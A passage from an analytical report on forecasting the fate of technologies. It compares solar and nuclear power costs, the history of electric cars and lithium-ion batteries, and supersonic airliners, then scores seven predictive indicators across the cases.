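The actual price fell inside the wider band, but this is weak evidence for the method because an unchanged price of $0.82 would have fallen inside it too. The central forecast is a better test. It missed by a third, whereas a forecast of no change would have been four times too high.

Wright's law would have been a little less accurate. Installed capacity, a reasonable stand-in for cumulative production, grew from 137 gigawatts in 2013 to 1,411 in 2023, or about 3.4 doublings. With a 23% decline per doubling, the predicted cost is about $0.34.

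Extrapolating sales worked much less well than extrapolating cost. Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that rate continued. They warned that production trends were less dependable than cost trends. At that rate, capacity would have grown 70-fold from 2013 to 2025. Jäger-Waldau (2026) puts capacity at 2,953 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about 22 times the 2013 level.

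### Why nuclear power got more expensive

Uranium is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. Most of the cost is building the plant and paying interest on the borrowed money until the plant starts to earn, so delay alone raises the cost. If a company spends its budget evenly and borrows at 8%, interest adds about 23% to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, and about 53% if it takes ten. American plants finished around 1970 typically took about five years to build, while many finished in the 1980s took more than ten.

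Regulation caused some of the delay. Federal safety requirements multiplied in the 1970s, and regulators often applied new ones to plants under construction, so builders had to redo finished work. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania led to further changes. Farmer and Lafond point out that some of the extra cost went toward making plants safer. American companies also repeated designs much less than they could have. Several manufacturers and many engineering firms supplied them, and most plants differed in important ways from the one before.

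Researchers disagree about how much each cause contributed. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising labour, and that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. They also found that later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, which suggests that repeating a design isn't enough to lower costs. Arnulf Grubler concluded in 2010 that costs rose even in France, where one national company built standardised reactors.

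Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus replied in 2016 with construction costs from seven countries. Costs had fallen in South Korea, which kept building similar reactors at a regular pace, so they argued that rising costs are not inherent to nuclear power. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler objected that these figures left out interest during construction, which hid the cost of delay. The objection is serious for the United States, where delays were severe, but matters less for South Korea, where construction was quick. South Korea is the best evidence that steady repetition can lower costs, although it is only one country.

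Solar manufacturers had far more opportunity to learn by repetition than reactor builders did. Installed solar capacity has doubled more than 18 times since 1980, while the number of power reactors ever built, now roughly 650, has doubled little more than once. Even if nuclear costs had fallen as much as solar costs with each doubling, they would have dropped by only about a quarter.

### Solar and nuclear power in 2025 and 2026

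Falling module prices now lower the cost of a solar plant by less than they used to. In 2023 modules and inverters (which convert the panels' current for use on the grid) made up only about 39% of the cost of a large solar plant, according to IRENA. The rest went on items such as land preparation, mounting, cabling, labour and permits.

The average cost of electricity from new solar plants fell by 90% between 2010 and 2023, to $44 a megawatt-hour. It was still $44 in 2025, according to *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), and IRENA expects slower declines up to 2035. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* reports that module prices were roughly stable from 2025 into early 2026 and that China's solar industry association plans to cut production. Module prices were also flat from 2004 to 2008 and then fell by three-quarters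 in four years, so a short pause does not show that the trend is over.

Nuclear power generated about 9% of the world's electricity in the mid-2020s, down from a peak of about 17% in the 1990s. Political support grew in 2025, when the World Bank dropped its long-standing refusal to finance nuclear plants and Donald Trump signed orders intended to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. Technology companies have also signed contracts for nuclear electricity, including one for power from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner intends to restart.

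None of this is evidence of falling costs. The newest large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. Hinkley Point C in England was due to open in 2023, but its builder now expects to finish around 2030. Its agreed price of about $140 a megawatt-hour is about three times the average for new solar power. Solar panels produce nothing at night, but adding batteries, whose prices have also fallen steeply, removes much of this disadvantage. Dardour and colleagues report that the best combined sites deliver round-the-clock power for less than $85 a megawatt-hour.

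### The readings for 1980

| Indicator | Solar | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Missing | Unfavourable |
| Limiting input | Missing | Unfavourable |
| Parity gap | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| Paid niche | Favourable | Favourable |
| Repeat use | Favourable | Favourable |
| Reach | Favourable | Unfavourable |
| Attention | Favourable | Unfavourable |

Nuclear power's rising costs were already in print. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian had published a book about the industry's troubles in 1978. The limiting input was the time and skilled labour needed to build each plant, and both were getting more expensive. Utilities kept their reactors running, but this was weak evidence that they would buy more, because a finished reactor is cheap to run. American orders had nearly stopped by then. Reach was poor because engineers adapted the design for nearly every site. The favourable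 parity reading comes from the 1970s, when oil prices had soared and nuclear plants could compete with fossil fuels.

Solar power had good reach because the same kind of cell worked on satellites, lighthouses and refrigerators. Satellite builders had kept buying the cells for two decades. Attention was favourable because governments increased research spending after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, though much of that interest faded when oil got cheaper in the 1980s. The limiting input is harder to judge because solar modules depended on both purified silicon and a good deal of manual assembly, and module price records do not separate the two.

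Solar modules had to become roughly fifty times cheaper than they were in 1980 before large solar plants could compete widely, though no one could have known the exact target at the time. Prices had fallen 23% a year over the previous five years, and at that rate the drop would have taken 15 years. At the 10% a year that solar actually managed, it takes 37 years, which gives 2017. In 2018, new solar plants became cheaper on average than new fossil-fuel plants in China, India, Germany and several other countries among the 20 that IRENA compared.

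In 1980, forecasters could not yet see the steady improvement that now seems the most obvious signal. The yearly price series starts in 1975, so it covered only five yearly changes by then, and Gregory Nemet did not publish the compilation that supplies it until 2009. Gapminder's figures show the price falling from $115 a watt in 1975 to $32 in 1980, in 2021 dollars. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of $2.40 for 1990. The actual price was $10.53, and modules did not cost $2.40 until about 2010. Farmer and Lafond's method, had it existed, would have given a 95% band for 1990 from about $0.50 to $12.50, which includes the actual price near its top.

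## Electric cars, 1900 to the 2020s: a failure revived by its battery

Solar manufacturers paid for better panels partly by selling to satellite builders and lighthouse operators. Electric cars had no comparable market on the road. Lithium-ion batteries, which Sony began selling for portable electronics in 1991, revived them. By 2025 a quarter of new cars worldwide were electric, so the electric car is a success that was delayed by about a century.

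The checkpoint for this case is 1996, when General Motors (GM) began leasing an electric car called the EV1 and California dropped its first sales quota for cars without exhaust emissions.

### How petrol won

The 1900 US census counted 4,192 cars made in the country, of which 1,681 ran on steam, 1,575 (38%) on electricity and 936 on petrol, according to Gizmodo's *About 40% of American-made cars in 1900 were steam-powered*. According to IEEE's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025), electric cars were appealing because petrol cars were noisy and smelly and had to be cranked by hand, while steam cars took time to warm up.

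Petrol cars had already overtaken the others by the time the trade journal *Motor World* printed the census figures in September 1902, according to the Richmond Fed. Wealthy motorists wanted to tour the countryside, and petrol cars were much better suited to it. A kilogram of petrol holds roughly 12,000 watt-hours (Wh) of energy. Even an engine that wastes four-fifths of that gets about sixty times as much energy from each kilogram as a modern lead-acid battery can store. Drivers could refill a petrol tank in minutes, whereas recharging took hours and few rural places had electricity.

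Petrol cars then gained on electric cars in price and convenience too. Ford introduced the mass-produced Model T in 1908, and by 1912 a petrol car cost $650 and the average electric roadster about $1,750, according to Curbed's *A brief history of electric cars* (2017). Around the same time, Cadillac began fitting electric starters, which removed the need for hand cranking.

The historian David Kirsch argues that electric cars also failed because many people put off buying one, expecting a "miracle battery" any day.

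### Energy per kilogram

An electric car's range depends heavily on how much energy its battery stores per kilogram. The first three rows below come from *Advanced Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (Anderman, Kalhammer and MacArthur, 2000), an assessment for California's air-quality regulator, and the last comes from *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* (Ziegler and Trancik, 2020). The weights are for a 30 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery, which gave a family-sized car in 2000 a range of about 75 to 100 miles.

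| Battery | Wh per kg | Weight of 30 kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-acid | 35–40 | 750–860 kg |
| Nickel-metal hydride, in cars around 2000 | 50–64 | 470–600 kg |
| Lithium-ion, in cars around 2000 | about 90 | about 330 kg |
| Best lithium-ion cells, 2018 | over 250 | under 120 kg |

The last row leaves out the casing, cooling and electronics of a complete battery, so it makes the battery look somewhat better than it is. The lead-acid figure explains most of why electric cars failed for so long. Anderman and colleagues calculated that a family car with a real range of 150 miles would need more than 1,200 kg of lead-acid batteries, over half the weight of the car.

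### California's mandate and the EV1

In 1990 California ordered large carmakers to make zero-emission vehicles 2% of their sales in the state in 1998 and 10% in 2003. A panel of battery experts reported in December 1995 that advanced batteries would probably not reach commercial cars until 2000 or 2001, even if every step went to plan. As EPRI Journal's *Batteries for Electric Vehicles* (1996) describes, the regulator then dropped the 1998 quota but kept the one for 2003, and carmakers agreed to offer some electric models voluntarily. (EPRI is the research institute of the American electricity industry.)

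GM's EV1 was a two-seater designed from the start as an electric car. According to The Henry Ford's *General Motors' EV1*, GM claimed a range of 55 to 95 miles for the first version, and the Environmental Protection Agency certified 79. The later version came with a choice of batteries. Electric Vehicles News lists a 595 kg lead-acid pack that held 18.7 kWh and a 481 kg nickel-metal hydride pack that held 26.4 kWh, so the newer type stored 41% more energy and weighed 19% less.

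GM built only 1,117 EV1s, according to Green Car Journal, and leased them without an option to buy. The Henry Ford lists monthly payments of $399 in California and $549 in Arizona, while Green Car Journal reports that payments started at $640 before incentives and later fell as low as $349. When the leases ended, GM refused drivers' offers to buy the cars, took them back and crushed most of them.

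General Motors and its critics disagreed about whether anyone else had wanted an EV1. *GM Remains Committed to Electric Vehicles*, a company statement from January 2000, said GM had kept the tooling and could rebuild the production line if there was enough demand. A spokesman said in 2006 that only 50 of the 5,000 people on a waiting list had been willing to sign a lease. The documentary *Who Killed the Electric Car?*, released that year, argued that GM had barely marketed the EV1 and wanted California's rules to fail. A 1998 review of California's programme, reproduced by Tech Insider, found that lessees were very pleased with their electric vehicles, though cost, range and charging remained concerns.

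The critics were right that GM never tested demand properly, because it offered only a few hundred cars at a time in a few cities. But even that supply exceeded demand at first. GM built 500 of the first version and leased 400, according to *GM EV1 Set Stage for Tesla, Modern EVs* (Witzenburg, 2019). The leases were also priced far below cost. Anderman and colleagues reported that the advanced batteries in cars of this period cost from nearly $30,000 to more than $80,000 each, while three years of lease payments at $399 a month came to about $14,400. If GM had charged enough to cover its costs, even fewer people would have leased the EV1.

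### Batteries for camcorders and laptops

Anderman and colleagues estimated that developers invested more than $500 million in electric-car batteries between 1995 and 2000, but nickel-metal hydride modules stored about as much energy per kilogram in 2000 as in 1995.

Lithium-ion cells had a different market in camcorders, phones and laptops, whose users would pay extra for a lighter battery. Cars needed lighter batteries too. Lead-acid batteries had a huge market in starting petrol engines, but a starter motor needs only a short burst of power, so makers had little reason to store more energy in each kilogram. Ziegler and Trancik found that portable and transport uses drove the development of lithium-ion cells for most of their history. Annual sales were only 0.13 megawatt-hours in 1991, less than the capacity of two modern car batteries, but grew rapidly over the next five years.

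The price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97% after 1991, and by 13% a year from 1992 to 2016. Counting gains in energy per litre as well raises the rate of improvement to 17% a year. Our World in Data's *The price of batteries has declined by 97%* (2021) calculates that the cells for a 40 kWh Nissan Leaf would have cost $300,000 in 1991 and about $7,300 in 2018.

Researchers disagree about why battery costs fell. Ritchie, in *Electric vehicle batteries would have cost as much as a million dollars*, mostly credits what manufacturers learned by making more batteries. Ziegler, Song and Trancik (2021), in *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline*, broke the cost of a cell into its parts and compared the late 1990s with the early 2010s. About 38% of the saving came from packing more charge into each cell, 18% from cheaper cathode materials (the cathode is the positive electrode)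 and 14% from lower non-material costs. They attributed most of the decline to public and private research, mainly in chemistry and materials science, and a smaller share to economies of scale. Their method suits the question better because, as with solar panels, price and production records alone cannot show why costs fell. Their result also means that electronics customers did not pay for all of the improvement, because some of the research was public.

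Tesla's first car, the 2008 Roadster, ran on 6,831 cells of the kind used in laptops and could travel more than 200 miles on a charge.

### Prices and sales in 2025 and 2026

Lithium-ion packs for all uses averaged a record low of $108 per kWh in 2025, down from $139 two years earlier, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). Packs for electric vehicles averaged $99. The decline is still partly due to chemistry. Lithium iron phosphate, a cheaper type of cell that needs no cobalt or nickel, made up over 55% of the electric-vehicle batteries deployed in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency.

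IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that more than 20 million electric cars, including plug-in hybrids, were sold in 2025, or 25% of all new cars. The share was above half in China. Only about 5% of the cars on the world's roads were electric, because cars last a long time. The IEA expected the share of new sales to approach 30% in 2026. IEA's *Quarterly sales of electric cars break records in several key markets* (2026) reported strong growth in Europe, Australia and South Korea that spring, though demand had weakened in China and the United States.

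### The parity gap as seen from 1996

In 1996 an observer could have worked out the price per kWh of a laptop cell, but would have struggled to find a trend. Ziegler and Trancik reconstructed lithium-ion prices for the 1990s largely from figures that other researchers compiled in 2000 or later. Our World in Data gives their prices as $7,500 per kWh in 1991 and $181 in 2018, in 2018 dollars. If the price fell by the same percentage every year, it was about $3,800 in 1996.

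The US Advanced Battery Consortium, backed by American carmakers and the government, already had a published target of $150 per kWh for complete batteries, or about $225 in 2018 dollars. Ritchie estimates that cells make up 72% of the cost of a complete battery, which leaves about $160 per kWh for the cells. Cell prices therefore had to fall about 24-fold to meet the target.

Ziegler and Trancik found that different records of lithium-ion prices imply yearly declines of anywhere from 4.8% to 23%. The parity formula then gives these dates:

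| Yearly fall in price | Years to parity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 64 | 2060 |
| 13% | 23 | 2019 |
| 23% | 12 | 2008 |

The middle row is close to what happened, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted this in 1996, because both the 1996 price and the 13% rate come from the finished record. A forecaster in 1996 had at most five yearly price changes to work from, and the decline had been interrupted around 1995. If lithium-ion prices were as erratic as solar prices, Farmer and Lafond's error formula implies that a 22-year forecast from such a short record would typically be wrong by a factor of about nine.

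A forecast based on the car itself would have given almost the same range of estimates. *From 'get a horse' to 'get a car'* (Horn, 2025) quotes figures published in 1997 by Clayton Christensen, who developed the theory of disruptive innovation. Drivers needed a driving range of 125 to 150 miles, most electric cars managed 50 to 80, and their performance was improving by 2% to 4% a year. At those rates, electric cars would have taken between 11 and 55 years to meet drivers' needs.

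There was also good reason to doubt that lithium-ion cells could ever reach the target. Ziegler and colleagues' figures imply that in the late 1990s the cathode material for one kWh cost about $175, more than the $160 the target allowed for the entire cell. By the early 2010s it cost about $60. Larger factories alone would not have closed the gap. It took advances in chemistry, and nobody in 1996 could predict when those would come.

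### The readings for 1996

The second column judges the lithium-ion cell in its own market, portable electronics.

| Indicator | Electric car | Lithium-ion cell |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Missing | Missing |
| Limiting input | Missing | Missing |
| Parity gap | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| Paid niche | Unfavourable | Favourable |
| Repeat use | Missing | Missing |
| Reach | Unfavourable | Favourable |
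| Attention | Unfavourable | Favourable |

Batteries limited electric cars, and no one had published a price trend for the advanced types. The technology was also hard to extend to more vehicles because, according to a member of California's panel, each new combination of vehicle and battery would cost billions of dollars to develop. Press reports had treated California's retreat as a setback. Electric vehicles had a paying market in golf carts, but it did not lead to cars that could replace petrol ones.

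The cell looked much better. Makers of several kinds of device were paying for it, and Sony had already developed a version for cars. But judging the component instead of the product is a fair rule only if people in 1996 could have known which component to judge. They knew it was the battery, since the EPRI Journal called advanced batteries the key to the electric car's long-term success, but they did not know which kind. The panel had looked at about ten major development programmes. According to a National Academies review, the consortium's long-term hope was the lithium-polymer battery, a different design. In 2000 Anderman and colleagues still expected lithium-ion batteries to cost significantly more than nickel-metal hydride at early production volumes, and found that lithium-ion batteries typically lasted only two to four years.

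A better, narrower rule would have been to look for a component that limits the product and already sells elsewhere to customers who want the same improvement. In 1996, lithium-ion and nickel-metal hydride batteries fit that rule because both were selling in portable electronics. The rule would also have given buyers in 1900 reason for caution, since their miracle battery had only been promised. It also excludes expert systems, which were limited by a shortage of people to write rules.

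This narrower rule still benefits from hindsight, because this report proposes it after the lithium-ion cell had already succeeded. Testing it would require a list of products that failed even though their limiting component sold well elsewhere.

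## Supersonic airliners, 1960s to 2003: a steady trend that stopped

Electric cars waited almost a century for a good enough battery. Engineers built a supersonic airliner about when the trend in aircraft speeds implied they would, but almost nobody bought it. Supersonic means faster than sound, which travels at about 660 miles per hour (mph) at cruising altitude. Engineers call that speed Mach 1, so Mach 2 is about 1,320 mph.

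The supersonic airliner is a dead end because it ended up in a niche far smaller than forecast. The checkpoint is 1969, when the Anglo-French Concorde first flew and Boeing started building prototypes of a larger American rival, the 2707.

### Sixty years of rising speed

The table gives the official air speed record at the end of each decade and the cruising speed of a leading airliner of the time. The airliner speeds come from *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (1980), by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

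| End of | Official record (mph) | Airliner cruising speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48 | – |
| 1919 | 127 | – |
| 1929 | 358 | 115 (Ford Tri-Motor, 1926) |
| 1939 | 469 | 180 (Douglas DC-3, 1936) |
| 1949 | 671 | 300 (Douglas DC-6, 1948) |
| 1959 | 1,526 | 525 (Boeing 707, 1958) |
| 1969 | 2,070 | 600 (Douglas DC-8-61, 1967) |

The airspeed record grew by an average of 6.5% a year over the sixty years. Airliner speed grew by 4.9% a year from the Tri-Motor to the 707, with rates of 4.6%, 4.4% and 5.8% over the three steps between those aircraft. Few of the cost trends in the solar and nuclear case were as even. The record's growth even seemed to be speeding up. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020) puts the rise at about 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British research aircraft, the Fairey Delta 2, beat the old record by a wide margin, and at 129 mph a year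 from then until 1965.

Extending the airliner trend from the 707 gives Mach 2 in 1977. The official speed record gives a similar date. Each of the first four airliners in the table reached its speed 13 to 20 years after the record did. The record passed Concorde's 1,300 mph in 1958, which implies an airliner of that speed between 1971 and 1978. Concorde entered service in 1976. The trend therefore gave about the right date for the aircraft, but it didn't indicate how many airlines would want one.

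### Forecasts, options and public money

In *Trends in Commercial Air Transport*, the Boeing engineers Goodmanson and Romberg (1962) extended the curve of airliner speeds to Mach 2 or Mach 3 in 1970. They estimated that airlines would need some 450 supersonic airliners by 1975, excluding routes where noise would be a problem. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the American programme, estimated a market of 500 by 1990. The press assumed the aircraft would be built. Time's *Airlines*, from the 1960s, predicted that they would cross the United States in 2 hours 10 minutes by 1975.

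Airlines responded by reserving places in the production queue. Pan Am took six options on Concorde in 1963, and 26 airlines had reserved 122 of Boeing's aircraft by October 1969. Sixteen customers held 74 options on Concorde by 1971. An option costs far less than an aircraft and leaves the airline free to withdraw, so these options were stronger evidence that airlines feared being left behind than that they expected to make money.

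Governments took most of the financial risk. Goodmanson and Romberg had warned that no American manufacturer could afford to develop the aircraft alone, and President Kennedy committed the government to paying 75% of the cost. The government spent roughly $1 billion on the programme. Britain and France estimated in 1962 that developing Concorde would cost £150–170 million. That estimate had more than quadrupled by 1969, and the final cost was over £1 billion.

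Congress stopped funding Boeing's 2707 in 1971, before the company had finished either prototype. The House vote was 215 to 204. Pan Am and TWA gave up their Concorde options in January 1973, and the other foreign airlines followed. According to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*, the makers built 20 Concordes, of which Air France and British Airways took seven each and six never carried passengers. The two airlines paid far less than the list price for some of theirs. They flew Concordes until 2003, mostly across the Atlantic, and charged $12,000 or more for a return ticket. The Soviet Union's Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year.

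### Why it burned so much fuel

An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to balance drag, so the fuel it burns per mile is

W × c / (V × L/D),

where W is its weight, V its speed, L/D the ratio of lift to drag, and c the fuel its engines burn per hour for each pound of thrust. At Mach 2 a wing produces shock waves, which add drag. Concorde's L/D was about 7, against about 17 for a Boeing 747, the wide-bodied jet that entered service in 1970. Concorde was also about 2.4 times as fast, which almost exactly cancels that disadvantage. But its engines burned about twice as much fuel for each pound of thrust, so moving a tonne one mile took about twice the fuel. Concorde also weighed about 1.7 tonnes at full take-off weight for each person on board, compared with 0.8 tonnes for the 747. The two disadvantages together imply that it used about four times as much fuel per person.

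Figures for actual flights are a little lower. Based on hourly fuel use published by PBS, the American public broadcaster, a London to New York flight works out at 160 gallons a person on Concorde and 58 on an early 747, a ratio of 2.8. This assumes Concorde flew at top speed all the way and arrived in 2 hours 34 minutes. The real flight took about three and a half hours, so the ratio would be 3.8 at the same hourly rate. Invention & Technology gives a ratio of 3.5.

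Goodmanson and Romberg knew about the drag, but expected jet engines to become efficient enough at high speed to make up for it. That was reasonable if the competition was the jets of 1960. The 747 then arrived with engines that saved a great deal of fuel below the speed of sound by pushing a large mass of air backwards slowly. This method works poorly in supersonic flight, so supersonic airliners could not use most of the improvement.

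Fuel prices made this worse. Goodmanson and Romberg put fuel at about half of a supersonic airliner's direct operating cost, so a doubling of the price would raise that cost by 50%. In the autumn of 1973 the main oil exporters restricted supplies, and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within months. On 14 November a British minister told Parliament that Concorde used 0.45 lb of fuel per seat-mile, against 0.15–0.25 lb for existing jets. He added that its manufacturers did not think the price increases would materially affect sales (Hansard, *HC Deb 14 November 1973 vol 864 cc165-6W*). The manufacturers were wrong, but the oil shock can't be the main reason supersonic airliners failed, since Congress had dropped the 2707 two years earlier and Pan Am and TWA had decided against Concorde in January.

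### The sonic boom

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns its pressure waves, which merge into a cone-shaped shock behind it. People hear a bang as the cone passes over them. This happens along the whole supersonic part of the route, so the noise affects far more people than those living near airports.

The government tested public tolerance in 1964 by flying supersonic military aircraft over Oklahoma City for months. Residents made 9,594 complaints of damage to buildings and filed 4,629 formal claims. An airliner's boom would have been louder than those of most of the military aircraft, because the boom grows with an aircraft's weight. Goodmanson and Romberg concluded that even at 70,000 feet an airliner's boom would be objectionable and would break some windows, and that supersonic flights across the United States were "extremely doubtful." Time described the crossing in 2 hours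 10 minutes several years after that warning.

The FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) traces the decision to surveys in which the public objected to the noise.

### Speed and the cost of a seat

For forty years, faster airliners had also been cheaper to run. A faster aircraft makes more trips, so the same crew and airframe carry more passengers each day. Goodmanson and Romberg noted that, with one exception, every successful new airliner had lowered the cost per seat-mile. Because speed and low costs came together, nobody needed to ask which one airlines were buying.

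Above Mach 1, higher speed came with higher operating costs. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that, on the American designs of about 1970, a supersonic airliner would have cost 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as an equivalent ordinary jet. It would have done about twice the work, and its total operating costs would have been 35–45% higher. Speed reduces crew and capital costs, but it does not improve fuel efficiency.

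Making airliners larger was a cheaper way to increase their output than making them faster. Concorde, with 90 seats at 1,300 mph, produced 117,000 seat-miles an hour, and the 747, with 405 seats at 575 mph, produced about twice as many. Most passengers chose the lower fare. Airliners still cruise at about the speed of the 747, and *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, expected little increase in cruising speed over the following 50 years. But the same report found that fuel efficiency, which airlines were willing to pay for, had improved by 1–2% a year in new aircraft since the start of the jet age.

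Some passengers would pay more for speed. One model cited by the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that business travellers would pay 2.6 times their hourly income to save an hour of flying, and other travellers 1.3 times. On that basis, about 80% of New York–Paris passengers would choose supersonic flight if it cost 25% more, but only about 35% if it cost 75% more. Concorde's fares were far higher than most passengers would pay for the time saved. The general risk is tracking a measure that users do not pay for, and AI benchmark scores may be one.

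Forecasters could not have predicted the end of this trend by refining their statistics. The random-walk model used for solar prices allows for erratic progress, but it still assumes that the average rate of improvement will last.

### Did regulation stop a viable technology?

Ammous (2017), in *Slowdown*, argues that aviation has gone backwards, since commercial flights now take longer than they once did. Some writers blame regulators for this. Samuel Hammond and Eli Dourado argued in 2016 that the American ban on supersonic flight over land was badly designed because it limits speed rather than noise. A quiet supersonic aircraft would have faced the same limit as Concorde, so manufacturers had no reason to build one.

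The economics of aircraft production partly support this argument. Manufacturers spread development costs over every aircraft sold, so a smaller market raises the price, which shrinks the market further. The Office of Technology Assessment illustrated the effect with a supersonic airliner that sells 100 copies at fares 50% above normal. If better technology cut fares by 10%, sales would rise to about 175, and the longer production run would bring the total fare reduction to 17%. A ban that removes overland routes reverses this process, reducing sales and raising fares.

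The 1973 ban on overland supersonic flight, however, is a poor explanation for what happened to Concorde and the 2707. Congress ended the 2707 two years before the ban, and the Boeing forecast of 450 aircraft had already excluded the routes where the sonic boom mattered. Concorde could fly at full speed over the North Atlantic, the busiest long-distance market in the world, but only the national airlines of the two countries that built it bought any. Environmental opposition influenced the vote in Congress, but so did the cost, most of which the government was paying. The ban may well have discouraged smaller and quieter designs in the decades that followed, though.

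### Boom Supersonic and the end of the ban

That argument may now be tested. In June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the FAA to replace the overland ban with a limit on noise. The FAA proposed such a rule on 30 June 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Supersonic civilian flights in US skies take another step toward swift return*), and the administration wants the noise threshold by mid-2027 (King, 2026, *Trump Administration Wants New Noise Threshold For Supersonic Planes By Mid-2027*). NASA is testing an aircraft shaped to make only a quiet "sonic thump" (Rowe, 2026, *Duffy proposes rule for manufacturers to make civil supersonic aircraft*).

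The leading company is Boom Supersonic of Colorado, whose small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025. Boom plans an airliner called Overture, with 60 to 80 seats and a speed of Mach 1.7. Over land it would fly more slowly, at a speed and height where the air bends the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground. Boom first ran the core of its prototype engine in November 2026 (Ryan 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). It aims to start carrying passengers in 2029. United Airlines has a conditional order for 15 of the aircraft, but its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that Overture would take longer (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*).

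High fuel use is still the difficulty. Boom Supersonic's *Supersonic Air Travel Fuel Consumption* estimates that Overture would burn two to three times as much fuel per seat as premium-class travel on ordinary jets. The gap with an average seat would be wider, because premium seats take up more cabin space.

Boom also intends to sell the engine core in turbines that generate electricity for AI data centres (Kardoudi 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). This resembles the battery's route through camcorders and laptops. Turbine customers would help pay for a cheaper and more reliable core, but they have no reason to pay for reducing the aircraft's drag at Mach 1.7.

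### The readings for 1969

| Indicator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Favourable |
| Limiting input | Favourable |
| Parity gap | Unfavourable |
| Paid niche | Missing |
| Repeat use | Missing |
| Reach | Unfavourable |
| Attention | Favourable |

Steady improvement, the limiting input and attention all gave false positives for supersonic airliners. Steady improvement was the most misleading, because the speed trend was long and regular, and prototypes that continued it had already flown. Airliners in service had gained little speed since 1958, but that looked like a pause before the next step. The limiting input was fuel, which had been cheap for more than a decade. Anyone who chose public tolerance of noise as the limiting input instead would have judged that signal unfavourable.

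The parity gap gave the right answer if measured in money. Boeing's engineers had forecast better returns from a supersonic airliner than from the jets of 1960, but Pan Am had since asked for a 747 with seat costs 30% below the 707's. A supersonic airliner that matched the 707 on seat cost would have cost 43% more per seat than a 747 that met that target. Reach was unfavourable because the sonic boom confined the aircraft to ocean routes.

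No airline had yet sold a supersonic ticket, so there was no evidence of whether a niche of customers would pay to fly supersonic or do so repeatedly. Counting the airlines' purchase options as paying customers would have added a fourth false positive.

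## Which indicators separated the cases, and whether they hold in larger samples

Supersonic airliners are the last of the seven technologies, counting solar and nuclear power separately. The table shows all the readings for the seven, with F for favourable, U for unfavourable and a dash for missing. A reading was right if it was favourable for a delayed success or unfavourable for a dead end or a stall. A cross marks each wrong reading.

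| Indicator | Neural networks, 1998 | Expert systems, 1990 | 3D television, 2012 | Solar power, 1980 | Nuclear power, 1980 | Electric cars, 1996 | Supersonic airliners, 1969 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Delayed success | Dead end | Dead end | Delayed success | Stall | Delayed success | Dead end | |
| Steady improvement | – | – | – | – | U | – | F ✗ | 1 of 2 |
| Limiting input | F | U | U | – | U | – | F ✗ | 4 of 5 |
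| Parity gap | – | F ✗ | U | U ✗ | F ✗ | U ✗ | U | 2 of 6 |
| Paid niche | F | F ✗ | U | F | F ✗ | U ✗ | – | 3 of 6 |
| Repeat use | F | – | U | F | F ✗ | – | – | 3 of 4 |
| Reach | F | U | F ✗ | F | U | U ✗ | U | 5 of 7 |
| Attention | U ✗ | F ✗ | F ✗ | F | U | U ✗ | F ✗ | 2 of 7 |

In all, 20 of the 37 readings were right. Tossing a coin would have got 18 or 19.

Reach and the limiting input separated the cases best. Reach misclassified 3D television and electric cars. The limiting input misclassified only supersonic airliners, because fuel was cheap in 1969. Repeat use classified three of four cases correctly but misclassified nuclear power, because utilities kept running their reactors after they had almost stopped ordering new ones.

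Having a paid niche did not separate the delayed successes from the failures in these cases. Two of the three delayed successes had one (neural networks and solar power), as did two of the three failures that could be assessed on this indicator (expert systems and nuclear power). The third delayed success, electric cars, had no useful niche of its own before it succeeded.

Steady improvement could be assessed as an indicator in only two of the seven cases, because the published record for the other five was too short or did not exist. Nuclear power's rising costs were a fair warning, but the rising speed of aircraft misled almost everyone.

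The parity gap was right only about 3D television and supersonic airliners, and attention only about solar and nuclear power. Both scores partly reflect how the categories are defined. A delayed success must first disappoint people, and a dead end or a stall must have been forecast to do better than it did, so collecting these cases means collecting examples of misleading attention. Attention would score better in a sample that included technologies that drew excitement and promptly deserved it, such as the smartphone. The definitions also lower the parity gap's score, because a delayed success is usually still far behind its rivals at the checkpoint. In 1980 solar power was decades from competing with coal, so the unfavourable reading was correct about the timing and wrong only about the eventual outcome.

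The scores also depend on whether nuclear power counts as a success. A reader might reasonably say it does, because it still generates electricity on a large scale. Repeat use would then be right in four of four cases, while reach would drop to four of seven and the limiting input to three of five.

### What seven cases can prove

Suppose that an indicator had been right in all seven cases. If its true error rate is e, and the cases are independent, the chance of seven correct readings in a row is (1 − e)⁷. The largest error rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

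(1 − e)⁷ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) ≈ 0.35.

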